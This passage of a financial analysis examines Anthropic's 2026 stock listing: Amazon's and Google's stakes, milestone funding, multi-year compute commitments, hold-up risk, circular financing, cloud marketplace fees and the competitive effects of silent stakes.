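| Outstanding, plus all of Amazon's notes | 14.77 billion | $1.23 trillion | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | 19.2% | 9.8% |

The often-quoted 23.6% overstates Amazon's likely long-term share because it includes the shares Amazon could still receive but leaves out those due to employees and others. Amazon's fully diluted share of 19.2% includes both, but assumes that all employees stay long enough to receive their shares and that Anthropic issues no others. If Anthropic paid a dividend today, Amazon's portion would be closest to 14.6%.

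Similar confusion arose before the listing. On 10 November, Anthropic announced a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and valuations in that day's headlines ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced the differences to the share counts used to calculate them.

### Milestone funding

In April 2026, Google and Amazon each promised Anthropic money payable only when agreed targets were met, but the targets were very different.

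Rijo reports that Google can tie its $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic could therefore miss out on that money by selling too little. Amazon's $20 billion facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic, so delays at Amazon's data centres could hold up the funding.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Milestones | Anthropic's revenue | Computing capacity Amazon delivers |
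| Already paid | About $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Left after the listing | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Details blacked out | Revenue targets | Units of capacity |

According to the accounts AllMind quotes, Amazon's facility expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public, which means around May 2029. Anthropic can draw the money by issuing new convertible notes or, within the cap, ordinary shares. Since Amazon is already at or near its cap, it may have to accept notes, waive the cap or sell some existing shares.

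Much of the money paid so far did not depend on milestones. Amazon bought its $5 billion of Series H stock under an option to join later funding rounds, and Google also used an option to buy $10 billion of stock at the listing. These two purchases make up $15 billion of the roughly $25 billion paid. It is unclear whether Anthropic had to meet a target to get Google's other $10 billion.

By investing $10 billion early, Google gave up the chance to withhold it until Anthropic met its targets. This suggests that Google mainly wanted to buy shares at the listing price because it expected them to rise, rather than to use the funding to pressure Anthropic.

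Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity Amazon must deliver. US securities rules allow a company to do this in a filed contract if it treats the information as confidential and considers it immaterial to investors. Without the targets, outsiders cannot tell how hard it is for Anthropic to qualify for Google's last $10 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year, so a target that looked ambitious in April could have been easy to meet by November.

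### Whether revenue targets encourage faster selling

Funding tied to revenue gives a company an extra reason to increase sales quickly. Suppose Google would pay $10 billion once Anthropic's annual revenue reached $100 billion, and that revenue was now $98 billion. A new product that brought in $3 billion a year would also trigger Google's payment. Managers might launch it sooner, cut prices to win customers or accept a contract they would otherwise have refused.

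The argument is weaker than the size of the sum makes it seem, because Google receives shares or notes in return for the $10 billion. If Anthropic missed the target, it could sell them to someone else. Missing it would therefore cost Anthropic the difference between Google's terms and the next best offer.

For a listed company of Anthropic's size, that difference should be small. If Anthropic had to offer other investors a 3% discount to raise $10 billion, the discount would cost about $300 million, less than two days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Missing a target could also worry investors and lower the share price, but poor sales would probably do that even without an agreement with Google.

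Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion in cash, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic expected the listing to add about $117 billion, including most of the $81.3 billion from the public offering.

These sums total about $248 billion, if Anthropic had spent little of its earlier cash by November. Google's last $10 billion would add 4% to that, and Amazon's $15 billion another 6%. Before the listing, the two companies still had $35 billion to pay, equal to more than a quarter of Anthropic's cash. The promised money mattered more then, though even in May Anthropic raised $50 billion of new money in a single round.

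Anthropic needs some of this cash for its contractual commitments. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of them falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. The cash would cover about three and a half years at that rate, but the payments could grow. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at $895.4 billion, more than three times its cash. Computing costs can also affect results quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity.

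If Anthropic's business weakened, its revenue would fall short of Google's targets just as other investors became reluctant to buy shares. Anthropic would then need Google's $10 billion in milestone funding more but would struggle to get it, and Google could ask for more in return for relaxing the targets. Until the facility expires in 2029, Amazon's $15 billion would be more reliable because it does not depend on sales.

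For now, the commitments Anthropic must pay within a year give it a much stronger reason to increase its sales than Google's targets do. The commitments are seven times as large as Google's remaining payment, and Anthropic gets no shares back if it struggles to pay them.

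## Commitments to buy cloud computing and chips

Anthropic has promised to spend far more with Google and Amazon than the two companies have invested in it. According to Lichtenberg, who cites the final prospectus, Anthropic must spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Both sums are due "regardless of actual usage". These minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion a year for Amazon.

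This kind of promise is a minimum-spend commitment, which requires the customer to pay a supplier a fixed sum over some years whether or not it uses the service. Both contracts include a "true-up", which Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, describes as a payment that covers any shortfall. If a customer commits to $100 of computing and uses $70, it still pays the other $30. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, adds that the contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end either contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

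An option gives the customer a right to buy, but no duty. With an option on chips, Anthropic could decline to buy them if demand for Claude fell. Exclusivity limits which other suppliers the customer may use. For example, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to use a rival's data centres. Anthropic buys computing power from many companies, so neither of its two contracts can be fully exclusive.

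A large minimum purchase commitment can have some of the same effect as exclusivity. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, using more of Amazon's capacity adds nothing to its bill, so a rival supplier would have to offer capacity almost free to win that work. This did not matter in 2026, because Anthropic was short of computing power.

### The commitments and Anthropic's revenue

The two minimums average $27.5 billion a year. That is 84% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 at an annual rate ($16.3 billion over six months, or $32.6 billion a year), and 41% of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $68 billion a year. Payments probably start below the average and rise later, because the suppliers have yet to build much of the capacity.

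Anthropic's minimum purchases would stay the same even if its sales fell by half, and its customers have made no comparable commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than a tenth of the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend with Google alone.

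Anthropic says it allows for this risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites a December 2025 interview in which Dario Amodei said that the company planned its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. This means it expected a roughly 90% chance that demand would exceed the plan.

Demand exceeded Anthropic's plans. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for suppliers after Claude Code, a programming tool, and Cowork, a tool for office tasks, became more popular than the company expected. Cautious planning lowered the risk of paying for idle chips, but it left Anthropic short of computing power and more dependent on suppliers that had some to sell.

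### What Anthropic is buying

Most AI companies run their models on graphics processors (GPUs), usually from Nvidia. Amazon designed its Trainium chips, and Google its TPUs, partly to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says in Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 deal that Amazon's chips perform well "at significantly lower cost".

The two deals announced in spring 2026 cover up to ten gigawatts, half from Amazon and half from Google and Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A data centre's gigawatts include power for cooling and do not measure how much computing it does, since newer chips usually do more work per gigawatt than older ones.

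Some of the TPU equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom started running in 2026, and more should follow from 2027, according to 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October filing. Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity, partly from Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner notes that Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments because the price depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver and how Anthropic deploys it.

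Broadcom helps Google turn its TPU designs into chips that a factory can make. It is also leasing equipment to Anthropic for five years. The rent totals about $161.2 billion before interest, according to 每经网.

Anthropic therefore relies on Google's chip designs more than its contract with Google suggests. The minimum commitment to Google and the Broadcom lease total about $282.5 billion, excluding the TPUs due from 2028. A dispute with Google would not cancel the Broadcom lease, but Google could probably influence whether Broadcom may supply Anthropic with later generations of the chip.

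### Moving a model from one chip to another

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, and any group of chips with enough memory can in principle run it. Most of the work of moving a model to different chips is in the software that tells the chips what to do.

Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each have their own programming tools. Software can automatically translate a model from one chip to another, but the translated model often runs slowly, so engineers rewrite the most heavily used calculations by hand for the new chip.

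Engineers also have to divide the model differently for each type of chip. A large model does not fit on one chip, so they split it across many, and the chips constantly exchange results. The best split depends on how much memory each chip has and how the chips connect. TPUs link directly to their neighbours in a grid, while large Nvidia systems send data through central switches. A split that works well on one system can leave chips on the other waiting for data.

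Finally, engineers must check that the model still gives good answers. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change the word a model produces. In September 2025 Anthropic described two faults that affected Claude on TPUs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a bug in the software that translates programs for TPUs, sometimes excluded the most likely next word. Engineers took weeks to find the causes, partly because the faults appeared on only some of the hardware that ran Claude.

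Moving a model to different chips during training is riskier than moving a finished one, because a training run can last for months and small errors can build up. A company would normally finish a run on the chips it started with and wait until the next model to switch.

Anthropic has already done much of this work. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic built software to distribute its work across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, which took "years of significant investment". That time went into the whole system, so moving one more model should take much less. A company that had only used Trainium would be far more dependent on Amazon. In a dispute, Anthropic's main difficulty would be finding enough spare chips, since it already has software to run on most kinds.

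### How the promises changed

The published terms of Anthropic's early agreements mostly described each supplier's role rather than how much Anthropic would spend. Anthropic chose Google as its cloud provider in February 2023. When Amazon announced its first investment that September, it became Anthropic's "primary" cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips. In November 2024, Amazon invested again and also became Anthropic's primary training partner.

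In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's TPU chips. Anthropic said its strategy was to use chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, but that Amazon remained its primary training partner and cloud provider. A month later Anthropic signed a contract with Microsoft and announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States.

Anthropic's spring 2026 contracts set its minimum spending over several years. Its minimum with Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between Anthropic's October filing and the first amendment a week later, Rijo reports. Anthropic still called Amazon its primary provider in a statement carried by GIC, although its yearly minimum with Google is now one and a half times its yearly minimum with Amazon. Amazon may well have supplied more of the computing Anthropic used in 2026, but it is no longer due to receive most of the money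 Anthropic has promised.

### The argument from dependence

Many people worry that Amazon and Google have power over Anthropic because they supply its computing. The argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic needs scarce computing capacity to train and sell Claude.
2. Amazon and Google supply much of it.
3. Anthropic could not replace either company quickly.
4. Either company can therefore demand concessions for continuing to supply it.

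PitchBook (2026) raises a related worry, that if either company became less committed after the listing, Anthropic's sales and its funding would suffer together.

Economists call the last step the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set it out in 1978, and Oliver Williamson developed similar ideas. For example, a power station might be built next to a mine that sells coal at $50 a tonne, when coal from anywhere else would cost $70 with transport. The station's owner could have chosen another site before construction, but afterwards the mine can raise its price to almost $70 and still be the cheapest supplier.

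A hold-up can happen only when one side has made an investment that is worth much less with any other partner and the contract leaves room to change the terms. A contract that fixed the coal price for the station's whole life would prevent this particular demand, though the mine could still deliver late or send lower-quality coal.

For Anthropic, the equivalent of the $20 is the extra it would pay for replacement computing, plus the cost of moving and the sales it would lose in the meantime. The total depends on how much capacity other suppliers have and how soon Anthropic could use it.

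### How scarce the capacity is

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts support the claim that capacity is scarce. The company spent $5.0 billion, about half its $9.9 billion computing bill, on computing under short-term commitments. This "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year commitments, according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo, and Anthropic would not have paid so much for it if it already had enough capacity.

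The same purchase weakens the claim that Anthropic could not replace a supplier. The $5.0 billion it spent in one quarter exceeds the average quarterly minimum for either Google ($4.1 billion) or Amazon ($2.8 billion). Anthropic evidently found a large amount of short-term capacity at short notice by paying more, though some of it may have come from those two companies.

Anthropic could also move computing from research to customers. Kahn puts the cost of running models for customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Zinner's figures imply a total computing bill of about $9 billion for the same period, so most of the capacity went to other work, mainly developing new models. If Anthropic lost a quarter of its capacity, it could probably keep serving most customers by slowing its research, which would delay new models.

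### How much Amazon and Google supply

The two minimums add up to $231.3 billion, about 26% of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments that EconoTimes reports from the November amendment. About half of that total falls before the end of 2030, and the rest extends to 2045.

Other published totals are lower because they come from earlier filings or leave out some contracts. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters article published by KSL, counts six partners in a confidential draft. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) uses the October filing and counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz estimates about $800 billion from the same filing.

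The sums for individual suppliers, taken mainly from Zinner and 每经网, are also hard to compare because some are minimums and others are maximums. Cape Fear Advisors adds the contract with Akamai, which appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

| Supplier | Sum | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Due regardless of use |
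| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Due regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Due regardless of use, except for undelivered capacity |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years | Equipment lease for TPU capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | To 2033 | Due as capacity arrives |
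| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | To 2034 | Due as capacity arrives |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | From 2027 | If Anthropic buys all the planned capacity |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | | |

Amazon and Google account for 26% of the commitments but probably supply a larger share of the computing Anthropic uses today, because Microsoft's contract began only in November 2026 and AMD's first hardware is due in 2027. Anthropic could also spend more than the minimum with Amazon or Google. Its dependence on the two should fall as the other suppliers deliver, though TPUs from Broadcom would still tie it to Google's designs.

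### How quickly Anthropic could replace a supplier

A new supplier, SpaceX's AI business SpaceXAI, is quickly taking on a large share of Anthropic's computing work. Anthropic signed the agreements between May and October 2026 and expects all the capacity by December. It will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the Google and Amazon minimums combined.

That speed was possible because SpaceX already had data centres full of Nvidia chips. New sites take much longer because they need land, a power connection and chips that manufacturers have often sold years ahead. Even a signed contract does not guarantee chips on the promised date. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents was running late.

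SpaceXAI's capacity is also less secure. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore stop paying for chips it no longer needs, but SpaceX, which sells the rival Grok models, can also withdraw much faster than Amazon or Google could under their contracts.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it buys or leases chips itself and partners provide the buildings and power. Economists have long argued that owning an asset protects a company from a hold-up, but Anthropic owns very little so far. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Leasing chips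 directly gives Anthropic more control over how it uses them, but also makes it dependent on landlords and chip makers.

### What a supplier could demand

If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic, the breach would presumably be serious enough for Anthropic to end the contract. Anthropic would then no longer owe the rest of the $110 billion and could sue for damages. But a lawsuit would take years, and cloud contracts often limit the damages a customer can recover. The contract therefore protects Anthropic's money better than its daily supply of computing.

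If Amazon supplied 25% of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter, that capacity cost about $2.5 billion. Replacing it at a price 50% higher would add $1.2 billion a quarter, and losing 10% of sales for four weeks during the move would cost another $0.5 billion. On these assumptions, Anthropic would lose about $1.8 billion in the first quarter after losing Amazon's capacity, and it should refuse any demand that would cost it more than the total loss. If it could find no replacement and could not shift computing from research, it might lose 25% of its revenue, about $4.2 billion, every quarter.

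Amazon would lose a great deal too. Sean calculates that its contract with Anthropic makes up about 19% of the $578 billion of cloud services that customers have ordered from Amazon but not yet received. Amazon has also built data centres around Trainium, and their value depends partly on having a customer as large as Anthropic. If demand for Trainium is as strong as Jassy says, Amazon could find other users, but probably not for all the chips at once.

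Google may need Anthropic less, because it can use spare TPUs for Gemini and its other services, but its cloud business still relies heavily on Anthropic's orders. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) cites a May report that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of Google's disclosed order backlog. The later filings give a minimum of $121.3 billion over seven years, or about a quarter of the same backlog. It is unclear whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

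Williamson compared arrangements like these to an exchange of hostages, in which each side gives the other something it would lose in a dispute. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic work this way. If either company cut off Anthropic's computing, its own stake would lose value, so a threat to end supply completely is hard to believe.

Less drastic pressure would be more credible. Lichtenberg notes Anthropic's warning that cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Google could give Gemini the newest TPUs, and Amazon could be slow to fix faults or charge more for extra capacity. Some of this might not breach a contract, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary shortages.

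The minimums make it harder for Anthropic to respond to this kind of pressure. A customer without a commitment can leave over poor service, but Anthropic would still owe Amazon the full minimum, so moving work elsewhere would save money only on spending above that level.

Amazon and Google have the most power over capacity that Anthropic has not yet bought, because existing contracts protect much of its current supply. Anthropic's needs have grown so quickly that it keeps asking for more. It signed its hosting contract with Google in March 2026, and the two companies were still amending it in October. Each of those negotiations gave Google a chance to ask for something in return. If Anthropic's growth slowed, or the other suppliers delivered on time, Google and Amazon would lose much of this leverage.

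### Circular financing

Critics also object that the investors' money comes back to them. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, which pays them for computing, and they report the payments as revenue.

When Google invests a dollar in Anthropic, it receives a stake worth a dollar. Suppose Anthropic then spends that dollar on time on Google's TPU chips. Google gets its cash back and records a dollar of cloud revenue. If the computing cost Google 60 cents to provide, Google has in effect paid 60 cents for the stake, and it also reports an operating profit of 40 cents.

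As critics say, some of the investors' cloud revenue can come from their own money. Someone who saw only the revenue might think demand for Google's cloud was stronger than it was. Google may also record a gain if its stake in Anthropic rises in value, so its relationship with the company can improve its results in two ways.

But to earn the revenue, Google had to build the data centre, buy the electricity and give up the chance to sell the same capacity to someone else. It also took a risk, because the share could become worthless, and Google would then have given away 60 cents of computing.

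Investors' money also covers much less of Anthropic's spending than it once did. In the first half of 2025, Zinner reports, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so investors had to pay for around half of it. A year later, computing cost 55% of revenue. In October 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic still had over 90% of the money it had raised, so most of that money had not gone back to investors, and customers were paying the computing bills.

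The investments are also too small to cover the promised spending. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion, or 22% of the minimum commitments, and the milestone funding still to come would raise that to only about a third. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors. These groups overlap, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use.

Broadcom's arrangement fits the charge better, because Broadcom is lending Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom. Rijo explains that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for the leased equipment, and that Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years.

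Manufacturers have long lent customers money to buy their products. In the late 1990s Lucent lent heavily to young telephone companies that bought its network equipment. Many of them failed after 2000, and Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales. Anthropic is in a much stronger position than those companies were, with large cash reserves and fast-growing revenue, but its suppliers face the same two risks. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Amazon's Anthropic shares and notes would lose value, and Anthropic would struggle to pay for the data centres Amazon had built for it.

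## When an investor is also a reseller and a competitor

Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own cloud customers, so they collect some of the money that Anthropic later spends on their data centres. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to the final prospectus cited by Lichtenberg. All three companies also compete with Anthropic.

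### How a customer buys Claude from a cloud company

A company that uses Amazon's cloud can get Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers. The company's software sends requests to Amazon, which returns Claude's answers. Amazon counts the tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) and adds the charge to the company's monthly cloud bill. Google has a similar service, long known as Vertex AI.

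*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese article on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters obtained, explains that Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service, while the cloud company collects the payment and keeps a fee.

Buying through a marketplace is convenient because the customer's lawyers and security staff have usually approved the cloud company already. It can also save money. Many large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount with Amazon each year, much as Anthropic has, and they can often count Claude toward it. A customer that would otherwise fall short of its minimum gets some of its Claude use at no extra cost.

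Anthropic may have its own contract with the customer, but the cloud company manages the account, handles the billing and usually does much more business with that customer. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned in the draft that a dispute or delay in these collections could affect its cash flow.

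Amazon also has some protection as a lender. When its notes mature, it can recover the principal by reducing what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, Zinner reports. This would matter only if Anthropic's shares had become nearly worthless, since Amazon would otherwise convert the notes.

### What the cloud companies keep

Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025, or $351 million, according to a Reuters calculation that 龙 cites. Their share seems to have been much higher in 2026. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reports that fees to the cloud partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. Marketplace sales in those six months were about $7.8 billion, so the partners kept at least 35 cents per dollar.

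Amazon's fee formula could explain the increase. Amazon has received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Information. Gross profit here means what remains after Anthropic pays Amazon for the computing that runs Claude. If that computing cost $68 per $100 of sales, Amazon would receive half of the remaining $32, or $16. If the cost fell to $30, Amazon's half would be $35.

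Under this formula, Amazon benefits whenever Claude becomes cheaper to run. The formula would also explain why Anthropic paid the cloud companies only about $1.3 million in 2024, when there was probably little profit to share. Google and Microsoft may have different terms. PYMNTS reported in February that Anthropic forecast $1.9 billion in fees for all of 2026, but the fees had exceeded that amount by June.

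Anthropic therefore earns much more from a direct sale. If a customer spends $100 and the computing costs $30, Anthropic has $70 left when it sells directly but only $35 when it sells through Amazon. In return for the other $35, Anthropic gets access to a customer it might not have reached.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue is involved

The marketplaces' share of revenue rose quickly until the middle of 2026 and then fell. The table combines percentages from 龙, Lichtenberg and EconoTimes with Anthropic's revenue for 2023 onwards, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter figures are the nine-month total minus the first half.

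| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Through marketplaces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | About $5 million | 11% |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $124 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $2.16 billion | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | About $7.8 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $6.8 billion | About 40% |

One quarter of data is too little to show a lasting change, but it suggests that Anthropic's direct sales were growing faster than its sales through cloud providers.

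The 47% for 2025 covers Amazon and Google alone, while the 2026 percentages include Microsoft. None of these figures separates Amazon's sales from Google's.

Businesses and software developers who pay by usage depend more on the marketplaces than Anthropic's customers do overall. Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), another Chinese report on the draft. If all marketplace customers paid by usage, Amazon and Google handled about 57% of usage revenue.

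OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's closest rival, disputes how Anthropic counts these sales. Because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, it records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI reportedly told its investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules. Subtracting the fees would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by 8% and its revenue for the first half of 2026 by at least 17%.

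### The conflicts of interest that Anthropic discloses

In law, a conflict of interest usually means that someone with a duty to another party has a personal reason to neglect that duty. As nonvoting minority shareholders, Amazon and Google generally have no duty to put Anthropic's interests first. Their conflict is commercial, because each company earns money from Claude in some ways and loses money to it in others.

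Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lichtenberg picks out three specific risks:

- The cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their own platforms.
- They may give computing power to their own products first, or to other AI companies they have invested in.
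- They may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete with it.

What Amazon and Google know about Anthropic's prices could affect how much computing capacity they allocate to it and how hard they promote Claude.

Google might see, for example, that a bank spends $2 million a year on Claude at a 15% discount and that its agreement ends in March. A Gemini salesperson who knew this could offer a slightly lower price in February. Companies often use contracts and internal barriers to keep such information from their sales teams, but it is unclear how strict the rules in Anthropic's agreements are.

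Amazon also has some rights to use Anthropic's models to build small models for internal use, according to reporting by The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI: Amazon-Anthropic relationship evolving*. The technique, called distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. Some Amazon engineers used it because they feared Claude would become more expensive.

A prospectus is weak evidence that any of these harms has occurred. Companies going public list a wide range of possible problems, partly because investors can sue over risks they left out. Amazon and Anthropic have had disagreements, though. Anthropic was frustrated that Bedrock engineers were slow to add new Claude features, and Amazon's engineers could customize Claude only to a limited extent.

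Poor execution and scarce computing capacity could explain the delays just as well as favouritism. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *AWS Faces Backlash Over Limits on Anthropic's AI* that Amazon promoted Claude heavily to its cloud customers but mishandled Bedrock. A company trying to hold Claude back would probably not promote it.

### Whether Amazon gains by steering customers to Nova

Suppose a customer wants to spend $100 on an AI model, that every model the customer could choose costs $30 to serve, and that Amazon takes half the gross profit on Claude. These numbers are invented and leave out research costs and any profit Amazon makes on the computing itself.

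| What the customer buys | Amazon's own profit or fee | Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic's gain | Total for Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova from Amazon | $70 | None | $70 |
| Claude through Amazon | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| Claude directly from Anthropic | None | $10 | $10 |
| Gemini from Google | None | None | None |

Amazon would earn the most by selling Nova, but some customers would refuse it. If those customers bought Claude directly from Anthropic, Amazon would receive $10 rather than $40. Pushing Nova would therefore earn Amazon more only if more than half the customers accepted it.

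Amazon's stake does not change that threshold. If Amazon owned no shares in Anthropic, it would earn $70 from a customer who accepted Nova, $35 from one who used Claude and nothing from one who left, so it would still need half of the customers to accept Nova. The fee affects this decision much more than the stake does. A large fee gives Amazon less reason to steer Bedrock customers away from Claude, though it also reduces what Anthropic earns there.

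### The rival models

Google has a stronger competing model than Amazon does. It sells Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips, to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. When a customer chooses Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale but may still earn something as Anthropic's supplier, reseller or shareholder.

Amazon's Nova is a weaker rival to Claude. The Information reported that Amazon struggled to build language models as good as Anthropic's, and that executives in its cloud business worried that too many Amazon products relied on Claude. Those products include Kiro, a coding tool, Quick, an assistant for office work, and a shopping version of Alexa. Gizmodo notes that Amazon is also reportedly preparing an AI agent that looks for security flaws in software, one of the things Claude does best.

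Amazon's use of Claude in its own products became a source of tension in 2026. Amazon had been paying for computing by the hour, but under a renegotiated agreement it will pay by the token from 2027. Suppose an hour of computing costs $10 and produces five million tokens, or $2 per million. If Amazon's engineers doubled the number of tokens produced per hour, the cost would fall to $1 per million under the old arrangement. At a fixed price of $2 per million tokens, Amazon would not get that saving.

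Amazon denies that Anthropic's pricing changes will raise its costs, but it has been considering OpenAI's models and other alternatives, according to The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026). If The Information's account is right, Amazon accepted less favourable terms despite being Anthropic's largest shareholder, which suggests that its stake gave it little power over Claude's price.

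Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. In February 2026 it committed $50 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round, according to an episode of The Information's podcast, *Block's 40% Layoff, Netflix Drops WB Bid, Anthropic vs Pentagon* (2026). The $50 billion is a maximum, and it exceeds the $33 billion that Amazon has paid or could still pay Anthropic. According to Parekh, OpenAI will use Amazon's data centres, Amazon's cloud business will sell OpenAI's models, and Amazon can use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

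Anthropic's warning about suppliers favouring other companies they have invested in therefore applies to Amazon. If Amazon had too few chips for both Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have to choose between them. The OpenAI deal also gives Amazon a second well-known model to offer on Bedrock. Amazon would lose less if Claude left, so it has a stronger position in negotiations with Anthropic.

### How a silent stake can weaken competition

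An investor can have a reason to compete less hard with a company it partly owns, even if it has no vote there. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), by the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop, sets out the argument. It distinguishes a financial interest, which is a claim on a rival's profits, from control over the rival's decisions. A financial interest changes how the investor runs its own business, while control can change how the rival runs its business. Class N shares closely match the definition of a silent financial interest, which is a claim on profits without any control.

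Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and loses 100 customers, 30 of whom switch to Claude. If each of the 30 earns Anthropic a profit of $1,000, Anthropic gains $30,000. Google's 13.4% share of that gain is $4,020, which it receives as an increase in the value of its stake unless Anthropic pays a dividend.

That return can make a price rise worthwhile. Suppose each lost customer had earned Google $1,000, for a total loss of $100,000, and Google collects an extra $98,000 from the customers who stay. The price rise would lose Google $2,000 without the stake, but with it Google gains $2,020.

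Google's return on each customer it loses is *s* × *D* × *m*, where *s* is Google's stake in Anthropic, *D* is the fraction of lost customers who switch to Claude (the diversion ratio), and *m* is Anthropic's profit on each customer who switches. In the example, this is 0.134 × 0.30 × $1,000 = $40.20. The stake affects Google's pricing in the same way as a $40.20 increase in the cost of serving each Gemini customer.

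Google could raise the price of Gemini without Anthropic's agreement or knowledge. Anthropic might also respond by raising the price of Claude, and customers of both models would then pay more. The same reasoning applies to quality, since Google would lose slightly less by delaying an improvement to Gemini if some of the disappointed customers went to Claude.

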